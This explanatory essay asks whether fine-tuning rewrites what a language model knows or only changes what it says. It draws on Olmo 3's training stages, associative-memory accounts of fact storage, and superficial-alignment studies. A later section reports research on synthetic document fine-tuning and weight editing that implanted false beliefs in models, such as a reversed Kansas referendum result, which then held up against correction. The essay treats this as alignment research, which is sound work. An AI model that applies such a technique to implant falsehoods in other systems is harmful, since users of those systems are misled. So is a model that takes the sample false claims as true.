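# Does fine-tuning rewrite what a language model knows, or only change what it says?

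## How language models store facts and what later training does

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn input into output. Developers set those weights in two broad phases. The first, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code to produce a base model, which can continue a document about almost anything but is erratic as an assistant. Fine-tuning is any further training of the weights, on much smaller and more carefully chosen data. Developers usually call the whole series of later stages post-training.

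A base model learns many facts and opinions from human-written text. Fine-tuning changes which of them the model expresses. Sometimes the developer intends the change, and sometimes the model stops giving an answer it used to get right. Researchers disagree about what happens in the weights to an answer the model no longer gives. Following that disagreement requires some idea of what each stage of training does and how a network could store a fact.

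### One model, stage by stage

Most developers don't release their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published nearly everything behind its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion or 32 billion weights. In its November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 calls this record of data and intermediate model versions the "model flow". Olmo 3 is much smaller and weaker than the leading models of late 2026, but its training stages follow a common order.

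*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%. Training rewards the network for assigning high probability to the token that came next in the text. This objective does not distinguish true text from false, so where the web gives several answers to a question, the network does best by assigning them probabilities roughly in proportion to how often each appears in that kind of context.

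Mid-training uses the same objective as pretraining but different data. Olmo 3's mid-training uses 100 billion tokens weighted toward maths and code. About 14% of the data is machine-written questions and answers, and another 6% is instructions with responses. A shorter stage on long documents follows. Ettinger and colleagues count both stages as part of base training, which as a whole takes over 90% of the computing. The "base" model has therefore been trained on millions of questions with their answers before fine-tuning, so comparing it with the fine-tuned model understates how much question-answering training came early.

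Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a prompt with a finished response and trains it to reproduce the response token by token. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for ordinary chat, trains on 2.15 million prompts covering conversation, maths, code, tool use and refusals of harmful requests. Other language models wrote many of the responses. This stage starts from a version that has already had SFT on step-by-step reasoning because, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, doing so first improved maths and code without making the answers longer.

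Preference training teaches a model by comparing responses. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) on about 260,000 pairs of responses, raising the probability of the chosen response in each pair relative to the rejected one. In many pairs, the chosen response comes from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model. The model learns mostly from the difference between the two. When Ettinger and colleagues gave a 7-billion-weight reasoning model more SFT on the chosen responses alone, its benchmark average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead trained it to prefer those same responses over the weak ones, the average rose to 72.9.

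In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each of about 172,000 prompts. Each answer gets a reward. For example, a checker gives a maths answer 1 or 0, and another language model grades a chat reply between 0 and 1. The training then compares each reward with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, those two get +0.75 and become more likely, while the other six get −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This sort of reinforcement learning therefore acts on answers that the model already produces at least occasionally.

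### What a model "knows" and what it "says"

Given the words "The capital of Australia is", a model returns a list of probabilities for what comes next. Suppose Sydney gets 45% and Canberra 40%. A user who sees only the most likely continuation gets a wrong answer, even though the model's weights clearly hold something about Canberra, and a slight shift in either number would change the answer to Canberra. Most of the research therefore distinguishes between stored and expressed facts. A stored fact is one that the weights hold, as shown when the model produces it under at least some favourable conditions (which conditions count as favourable is disputed). An expressed fact is one the model gives when asked in the ordinary way. Here, "knows" refers to stored facts and "says" to expressed ones.

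Opinions work similarly, except that there is no correct answer. A model that assigns a 55% probability to supporting a policy and 45% to opposing it can seem to hold a settled view if a user only sees the more likely reply.

Olmo 3 shows how much the facts a model expresses can change between training stages. PopQA tests short factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The 7-billion-weight Instruct model scored 16.5 after SFT, 20.7 after DPO and 14.1 after reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-weight version also rose and then fell (23.7, 28.5, 25.0). These changes are unlikely to be due to chance, since Ettinger and colleagues put the typical variation between runs of this test at about 0.16 points. It also seems unlikely that DPO's preference pairs about code, maths and chat taught the model thousands of obscure facts and that reinforcement learning then removed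 them. Longer replies or more guessing could explain much of the change, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

### Facts as links in a matrix

A language model's store of facts is usually described as an associative memory, in which presenting one item (the key) retrieves another (the value). *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces the mathematical form to Teuvo Kohonen's work of 1972. The idea was applied to language models more recently, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises two findings behind this use. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues showed that the feed-forward layers of a transformer, the network design behind most language models, behave like key-value memories, in which patterns in the input act as keys and the values they retrieve make particular next words more likely. In 2022 Kevin Meng and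 colleagues located facts by copying internal states from one run of a model into another to see which states mattered for the answer. They then altered individual facts by changing selected weights.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give a compact version. Each subject x has a vector k(x), which is its key. Each possible answer y has a vector u(y). Write f(x) for the stored answer to x. The whole memory is then one matrix:

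W = Σₓ u(f(x)) k(x)ᵀ

In words, take each subject's answer vector times its own transposed vector, and add up the results over all subjects. To look something up, multiply W by the subject's key and measure how well the product matches each answer:

s(y, x) = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

The model gives the answer with the highest score, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. All the facts are stored on top of one another in the same numbers, with no separate place for each.

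Two cities from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the consequence: Milan and "Bergadena", an invented town that fine-tuning places in Greece. Let Milan's key be (1, 0) and Bergadena's (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and their dot product, which measures overlap, is 0.6, as it might be for two names that both look like southern European cities. Let Italy be (1, 0) and Greece (0, 1).

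At first W holds only Milan's link to Italy, so its rows are (1, 0) for Italy and (0, 0) for Greece. Milan's key gives Italy a score of 1 and Greece 0, which makes Italy's probability 73% if these are the only two candidates. Adding Bergadena's link to Greece changes the second row to (0.6, 0.8), and Bergadena correctly gets Greece, by 1 to 0.6. Milan still gets Italy, but its score for Greece has risen to 0.6 because of a fact about a different town, and Italy's probability has fallen to 60%. If training continues until the new link is twice as strong, the second row becomes (1.2, 1.6). Milan's key then gives Greece 1.2 and Italy 1, so the model answers "Greece", even though Italy still has 45% of the probability and the first row, which stores Milan's link to Italy, has not changed.

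Researchers call such damage interference. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats leakage from the other stored pairs as noise, which grows with the number of pairs and shrinks as the keys get longer. It concludes that a memory can reliably recall roughly as many pairs as a key has dimensions. Nichani and colleagues put the limit close to the square of that number, because they require only that the right answer outscore the others on a fixed list, not that the matrix reproduce its vector exactly. With keys of 4,096 numbers, a usual size for a 7-billion-weight model, the two limits are about four thousand pairs and, ignoring logarithmic factors, about seventeen million. But the higher figure for a plain matrix assumes that no two subjects share an answer, which fails for facts such as which country a city is in.

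The single matrix is a simplification in other ways too. In a real transformer, earlier layers build the key, which depends on the question (Milan's country, Milan's mayor) as well as the name. Nichani and colleagues prove that even a one-layer transformer can store facts in either its feed-forward weights or its attention weights, which move information between positions in the text. Kaplan and colleagues cite evidence that large models use both, so W stands for the joint effect of many matrices. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative. It predicts which facts are more at risk than others but has no formula for how many will be lost.

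### Three things that can happen to an old link

Suppose, then, that a fine-tuned model says Milan is in Greece. The toy matrix allows three explanations.

Training may have overwritten the link. In that case, W no longer contains the term that joined Milan to Italy, so Milan's key gives Italy a score of 0. Rewording the question will not recover the fact, and the model has to be trained on it again.

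Alternatively, W may still hold the link, but fine-tuning has changed the earlier layers so that a question about Milan now produces the key (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). With Bergadena's link at its original strength, that gives Italy 0 and Greece 0.8. From the outside, this looks the same as erasure. The two can be told apart only if another wording of the question, or a repair to the earlier layers, still produces the old key, in which case the model answers Italy again.

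The link may also be intact but outweighed, as in the worked example. The key arrives as it should and Italy still scores 1, but Greece scores 1.2. Weakening Bergadena's link by a fifth would restore the old answer.

Actual training can mix these effects. Kaplan and colleagues show mathematically that a single training step on a new fact raises the correct answer's score and lowers the score of whatever the model was predicting instead. The toy model guesses Italy for Bergadena before it learns the correct answer. The correction lowers Italy's score along Bergadena's key, and six-tenths of that reduction also applies to Milan, so one step both strengthens the competitor and weakens the original. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) likewise separate a shift that hides many old facts together from a slower erosion of individual facts. They stress that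 one cannot distinguish an erased fact from a hidden one using accuracy at a single moment in training. They relate this to the distinction that psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone made in 1966 between what a person's memory holds and what the person can retrieve. Olmo 3's lower PopQA scores after reinforcement learning fit any of the three explanations.

When a fine-tuned model stops giving an answer that the base model gave, training may have overwritten the old link, made it inaccessible, or left it in place but outweighed it. The question is how much of each happens. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and that later training mostly picks a format and style. If that is right, overwriting should be rare.

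If a model has lost accuracy because facts are out of reach or outweighed, better prompts or a light correction may recover them, but overwritten facts need fresh training data. A developer who wants to remove something, such as instructions for making a weapon, would prefer that it be overwritten, because an outweighed answer is still in the weights and someone else might bring it back with a little more training.

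Whether fine-tuning changes what a model knows or only what it says also affects where to look for the source of its views. If fine-tuning added a new view to the weights, the source should be in the fine-tuning data, and it can sometimes be found there. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that the company Goodfire had used Ai2's open post-training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. If fine-tuning only made the model favour one of the answers it could already give, those examples explain the shift, but the view itself came from the trillions of tokens the model was trained on earlier.

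## The case that fine-tuning selects from what pretraining stored

The main reason to think that fine-tuning selects from what a model already holds is that a base model needs very little of it to answer much like an assistant. A thousand examples can be enough, and so can a prompt, which changes no weights. Both contain only a small fraction of the knowledge in the answers, so most of that knowledge must come from pretraining.

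### A thousand examples, or three

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named and first tested the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (here, the training that makes a base model an assistant) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. The web contains adverts, forum quarrels and patient expert answers, and on this view an assistant is a base model that keeps to the last of these. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

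Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit fiction forum and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts were varied, but the responses shared one helpful tone. The resulting model, LIMA, had no preference training or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of commercial assistants from April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

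Fine-tuning a smaller LLaMA model on sixteen times as many examples of the same kind did not improve its answers, as graded by ChatGPT, but using more varied prompts and better responses did. Adding 30 sample conversations to LIMA's training data raised its share of excellent replies in live dialogue from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations seem too few to teach a model to converse from nothing, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that it had already learned to do so in pretraining. They also acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

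Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token. They had a tuned model write a response, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the response so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, that token ranked first in 77.7% of positions and in the top three in 92.2%. Most of the tokens ranked lower than third expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Here", "cannot" and "sorry". In a response about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length all ranked first in the base model too.

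If tuning changes mostly style, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains a general description of a helpful assistant and three model answers. On 1,000 test prompts, graded from 1 to 5 by OpenAI models, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for the developer's tuned version. Llama-2-70B also did slightly better with the prompt than with tuning (4.74 against 4.67), but the smaller Llama-2-7B did worse (4.33 against 4.47). A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so any fact the base model gives under URIAL that isn't in the prompt was already stored in the model.

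*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found a similar result when base models were given examples and rough hints about what a response should contain. Their responses were as close to those of tuned models as the tuned models' responses were to each other. The hints supplied some of the information, so the resemblance doesn't come entirely from the base models.

The token counts make tuning look slightly more superficial than it is. In Lin and colleagues' method, the base model reads the tuned model's response so far before predicting each token, and once a response has begun with "sorry", the rest of the refusal is easy to predict. An average over tokens also gives little weight to the one word that makes a factual answer right or wrong. Prompting experiments avoid both problems because the base model writes the whole response.

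### The hypothesis as a program length

"Knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" are imprecise terms, and it isn't obvious how a thousand examples compare with a 1,011-token prompt. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure both by the length of a computer program.

A task T consists of a range of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of the task at score d is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least d:

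C(T_d) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ d }

Take grade-school maths problems at 90% accuracy. The program would have to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and do the sums, so it would presumably be very long. Now let the program use a model's weights, θ, free of charge:

C(T_d | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ d }

The first quantity minus the second is the information the model contains about the task at that score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model (b, d)-adaptable to a task if C(T_d | θ) ≤ b, that is, if some program of at most b bits brings it to score d. The hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex in themselves, but a pretrained model is (b, d)-adaptable to them with a small b and a high d.

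No general procedure can find the shortest program. Any program that works does set an upper limit, however, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues built theirs in three ways:

- A data program carries some training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before it answers. The model itself compresses the examples, so text that it already predicts well costs very few bits.
- A parameter program carries a small set of trained numbers to add to the weights. These usually form a LoRA adapter, a compact correction to weight matrices that otherwise stay fixed.
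- A prompt program carries a compressed prompt and leaves the weights alone.

The length covers the Python script and whatever data it carries, but not standard software libraries.

On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths word problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That is 545 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph. The code in prompt and data programs takes up between 2,832 and 3,704 bits, which leaves at most about 1,500 bits for anything about maths. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. The best scores on following detailed instructions, such as using no commas, needed much larger programs of a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

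These numbers are especially striking because Vergara-Browne and colleagues started from Olmo 3 at the end of its first pretraining stage, before its maths-heavy mid-training.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared stages of training. With random weights, no program they tried got the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the model could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible, and that post-training shortens the program needed to achieve it by several orders of magnitude.

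I would not give post-training all the credit for that collapse.

Mid-training took place between the two versions compared, and the developers had included training data for both GSM8K and the instruction test in post-training. The best scores could also require large programs. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, reached its highest GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly as much space as its own weights take up. A shorter program may exist, but nobody has found one.

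Reinforcement learning can improve a model by training even fewer numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and trained 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, which mix directions already present in its weight matrices. Its GSM8K score rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers.

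The model Morris and colleagues used had already been through instruction tuning, though, and its pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters. Morris and colleagues also cite an earlier study that reported a score of 88.2% for the same model before their training, so part of the gain may depend on how the test questions are worded and how answers are extracted.

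### Gains that keep coming

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that accuracy kept rising with more fine-tuning data, whereas the gains should run out quickly if fine-tuning only picks a style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy followed a power law, rising in proportion to D^(1/k), where D is the number of examples and k is a constant fitted to each model and task. If k were 4, every doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.19.

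Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the data grew.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA-trained model scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the maths-trained model scored 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84% of the time. This weakens LIMA's evidence more than its hypothesis, because a judge comparing whole responses can evidently prefer a model that is much worse at maths.

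Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the definition should include the target score. A task may need only a short program to reach 72% but a very long one to reach 95%, so scores can rise steadily with more data even if a short program achieves most of the gain. This counts against the idea that thousands of examples are needed to teach arithmetic from scratch. But it also makes the hypothesis a matter of degree. They decline to say what program length or score would count as superficial, so it is difficult to name a result that would refute them.

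In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) count a change as superficial if it affects only the model's last step, the matrix that converts its final internal state into scores for the next token. They kept the rest of a Llama-2 base model fixed and trained that matrix to imitate the chat version. This reproduced all of the chat model's improvement over the base model on tests of harmful and toxic output. It recovered on average 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, and 58% in maths.

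In one of their examples, a customer buys pastries costing $204, $160 and $330. The base model added up the wrong numbers. With the new final matrix, it set out the steps properly and found all three costs, but gave the total as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment also improves how the inner layers combine information.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the same method and found that it produced long, inaccurate programs. They see no reason why superficial changes should be confined to the last matrix. That seems right, since a prompt also changes the computation in the inner layers, and nobody thinks a prompt teaches arithmetic. Chen and colleagues' result shows that tuning does more than restyle the output, but not whether it adds a new ability or makes better use of an old one.

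The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert accepts the second reading but not LIMA's argument for it. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in Interconnects, he describes post-training as extracting and amplifying useful behaviours in the base model. He compares this to Formula 1 teams, which start the season with a new chassis and engine and then gain most of their speed by refining the rest of the car. Better post-training raised one of Ai2's models from 35 to 48 on an average of benchmarks, with most of its pretraining unchanged.

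Lambert argues that even if a few examples change a model a lot, it doesn't follow that post-training is superficial and needs little data. His best evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can beat training on millions of worked maths solutions, even though the model learns only from its own attempts. He concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and thinks it is often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data. Outsiders can't check that assumption for most commercial models.

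Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers fits the selection view well, since it builds on answers the model already gives. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews experiments on whether it can go beyond those answers. In some, the base model, given enough attempts, solved many of the same problems as its trained version. In others, models that had learned two functions separately then learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one to the result of the other, which they had never been shown how to do.

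Qu argues that the outcome depends on the base model. If the model sometimes produces a full solution, training makes that solution more frequent. If it can do every step but never combines them, training may stall. In Qu's tests on small models, training stalled until they were given some supervised examples of solutions that combined the steps. If the model can't do the steps, it needs other training first.

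*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), however, reports that training can teach behaviour the base model had almost no chance of producing, if correct rewards are given often enough along the way. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the size of the change to the model matters more than the name of the method, and that training which stays close to the starting model mainly changes how likely the model is to do things it could already do.

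### Skills and facts

Nearly all of this evidence concerns skills, and facts may behave differently. A skill applies to many questions, so a very short program can have a large effect. For example, if a model starts writing out its working, thousands of maths answers can improve at once. Facts have to be stored more or less one by one, because knowing which country Milan is in does not help a model work out which country another town is in.

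The program-length measure could also be applied to facts. Suppose a test asks for the countries of 1,000 obscure towns, with 200 countries equally likely and no clues in the names. Each answer takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so a program that supplied all of them would need about 7,600 bits for the answers alone. If a 4,358-bit program got a model to answer every question correctly, much of the information in the answers must have come from the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not run such a test. Their main tasks were maths, translation and instruction following.

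Raghavendra and colleagues ran a small test of factual knowledge, asking Llama-3-8B a direct question about each of 100 news events from after its training data ended. The base model got 8% right. After fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained none of the news, it got 32%, so the extra correct answers came from stored knowledge or better guessing. After training on the events themselves, the base model got 65% and the version already tuned for reasoning got 81%.

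Those scores mostly measure memorisation, because the training used the same direct questions. But the models could also use some of the new facts. One event was that Miley Cyrus had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023, and a follow-up question was who the artist's father is. After learning the events, the base model scored 37% on questions like this and the reasoning-tuned version scored 55%. So fine-tuning can add facts, which the "almost" in the original hypothesis allows for. In other experiments, fine-tuning has been used to implant false beliefs, or teaching unfamiliar facts has increased hallucination.

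In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for selection among facts. They gave four base models multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law, with a few examples in the prompt, and recorded each model's answers. They then made two training sets from questions that a model had got wrong, one with the correct answers and the other with the model's own wrong answers.

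In 45 of the 48 comparisons, the model trained on its own wrong answers did better than the one trained on the corrections. Mistral-7B scored 50% on a separate history test after training on its own errors and 29% after training on the corrections. It scored 68% after training on questions it had already answered correctly. When Ren and colleagues put the necessary facts into the training prompts, so that the model no longer had to recall them, most of the harm from the corrections disappeared.

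This is close to what the selection view predicts. The model benefits from learning how to express what it has stored, and gains little from corrections. But a four-option question can't distinguish a firm belief from a guess, so some of the "knowledge" that Ren and colleagues preserved may have been only a tendency to pick one option. The poor results from the corrections also suggest that fine-tuning on facts can damage the model, which a theory about style alone would not predict.

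### Little added, but perhaps something lost

A short program shows that little information had to be added to the model, but some may still have been lost. For example, an instruction to set every weight to zero takes a few dozen bytes and destroys everything the model knows. Prompt programs can't overwrite anything, but data and parameter programs can, and a maths test would not reveal whether the model had forgotten some geography.

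Developers do not use the shortest program either. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate that post-training for the Olmo 3 family used about 45 billion tokens. The existence of a 545-byte program that achieves good maths scores is little evidence of what Ai2's actual post-training did to other facts in the model.

Lin and colleagues found signs in their own comparison that tuning can lose knowledge. When asked whether Facebook's company had changed its name, the base version of Mistral-7B, prompted with URIAL, correctly answered that it was now Meta, while the tuned version answered that the name had not changed. Lin and colleagues suspect forgetting, but one question can't show whether tuning erased the fact or the model still stored it and gave a different answer.

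They also cite experiments in which one set of instruction data cut a LLaMA model's score from 42.5 to 30.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25. Another set cut a reasoning score from 36.9 to 2.8. These drops may partly reflect a new way of answering that the tests handle badly, but they are far too large for a change in style to explain fully.

The training method also seems to matter. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The LoRA models differed from the base model mostly in the first 5% of each sentence's tokens, while full fine-tuning shifted tokens throughout. A LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples was rated more factually accurate than a fully tuned one trained on 326 times as many.

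When the fully tuned models made things up, the wrong words often came from training examples about similar subjects. Interference in an associative memory would produce this pattern. Ghosh and colleagues call the result knowledge degradation, but they measured it from the models' responses and did not test whether another prompt or a little retraining would bring the old answers back.

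## The case that fine-tuning can write new beliefs over old ones

Raghavendra and colleagues taught a model news from after its training data ended, so the model had no earlier answers to replace. Showing that fine-tuning can rewrite beliefs requires a harder case, in which a model comes to hold the opposite of what it learned in pretraining. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) produced many such cases in *Believe It or Not*. They trained a model on false claims, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, then tried to argue it out of them and often failed.

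They measure "belief depth", the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like a fact learned in pretraining. "Belief" here covers what the model says, what it does with the claim and how it represents the claim internally.

### Forty thousand documents for one claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds. In one description, Kansans voted 52% to 48% in August 2022 to remove abortion rights from the state constitution. In reality, 59% voted against the amendment. The description also covers the campaign's slogans, the high rural turnout and the six-week abortion ban that followed.

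A language model uses the description to propose types of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then comes up with ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them, and revises them after a round of criticism. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each. A claim about how to bake a cake therefore had about 20 million tokens of training text, more than 25 times as much as Zhou and colleagues used to turn a base model into an assistant.

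The training data combined 40,000 ordinary web texts with synthetic documents that each began with a short tag. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned as an assistant. They trained it to predict the next token of each document, as in pretraining, but changed it only through LoRA adapters, each of which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

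W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67 million numbers. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, together they hold about one million. The model usually began to favour the false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with the least plausible claims.

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two cheaper methods. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation) arguing for each claim, and kept the most effective one. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which treats a layer's weight matrix as an associative memory. Given the key k for a subject, it looks for a change Δ that makes the matrix return a new answer v*:

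(W + Δ)k = v*, with ΔK₀ = 0

The columns of K₀ are keys collected from Wikipedia text, so the second condition stops the edit from disturbing other facts. AlphaEdit is built for short links, such as from "cake baking" to "450°F", so each description had to be split into single sentences. That puts it at a disadvantage with long stories, although giving it more rewordings of each sentence did not reliably help.

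### The cake in three tests

Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that do not ask about it. Slocum and colleagues asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, discuss temperature safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets, which depend on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and ambiguous responses did not count. Both SDF and prompting got models to apply their claims in such tasks, though less so for the most absurd claims, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

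Training on 40,000 rewordings of the same description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the questions were direct, but much less well when they were indirect.

SDF does not always generalise this far. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to direct questions, but not its behaviour in practical tasks. The difference may be partly because a model can use an oven temperature directly in a recipe, whereas it is less obvious what a view of the gig economy should change.

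Robustness is whether the model keeps asserting the claim when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the model that its recent fine-tuning had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim for several turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim. After the warning about false training, the prompted Kansas model and the AlphaEdit model both answered that voters had rejected the amendment, while the SDF model repeated the 52–48 result.

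Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering, and had it think critically for up to 1,200 tokens. It switched between the implanted claim and the true one partway through at most 10% of the time. In one answer about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still chose the implanted temperature, 450°F.

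The third measure, internal representation, used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The researchers trained it to separate true from false statements on unrelated topics, such as whether a named airline is a company. They then tested it on a multiple-choice question about each claim, answered once with the false option and once with the true one. For most claims outside the most absurd group, the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false.

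Researchers also used a stricter probe, which looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and real facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single 8-billion-weight Llama model and included 20 topics that they had not trained the model on. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe identified most of the false claims, but that need not mean the model disbelieved them. The probe seems to have relied partly on words such as "surprising", which were far more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

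### Claims too absurd to stick

Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 claims into four grades of plausibility, which largely determined how well SDF worked.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | SDF belief when challenged | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data ended (5 claims) | Assad's forces crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Usually held | Missed all |
| Events before the training data ended (5) | Kansas voters removed abortion rights | Usually held | Missed 3 of 5 |
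| Subtle technical falsehoods (5) | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Usually held | Caught |
| Egregious falsehoods (9) | Cakes bake at 450°F; gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often dropped | Caught |

The cake claim is in the lowest grade, partly because its description also recommends frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. These beliefs can be brittle. After training on the gravity claim, the model used the false formula, F = Gm₁m₂/r³, to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

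The probability the model assigned to the false answer before SDF was a good predictor of success, accounting for around 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

SDF works best in the grade that provides the least evidence for the rewriting view. The model had no old belief about events after its training data ended, and it often assigned a high probability to the false versions of those events from the start. The two middle grades are better evidence. In the Kansas case, the prompted model could still give the real result, so the model had clearly learned that result in pretraining. After SDF, it insisted on the opposite.

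### How long late-written facts last

If fine-tuning can write facts as pretraining does, those facts should also last, but facts inserted by direct editing often don't. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. They then fine-tuned it on one of four unrelated kinds of material: web text, other facts, film reviews or instructions with responses. For comparison, they tracked 100 facts the model had learned in pretraining and gave confidently.

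After editing, the model still gave about 80% of the pretrained facts, and further fine-tuning hardly changed that. It gave all of the edited facts at first, but after fine-tuning it generally gave a smaller share of them than of the pretrained facts. Edits made with ROME, a method that changes one layer, were lost faster than pretrained facts even though the new answers began with an average probability above 99%, compared with roughly 60% for the pretrained answers. The exception was MALMEN, which uses a second network to calculate the weight changes. Its edits lasted about as well as pretrained facts in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning.

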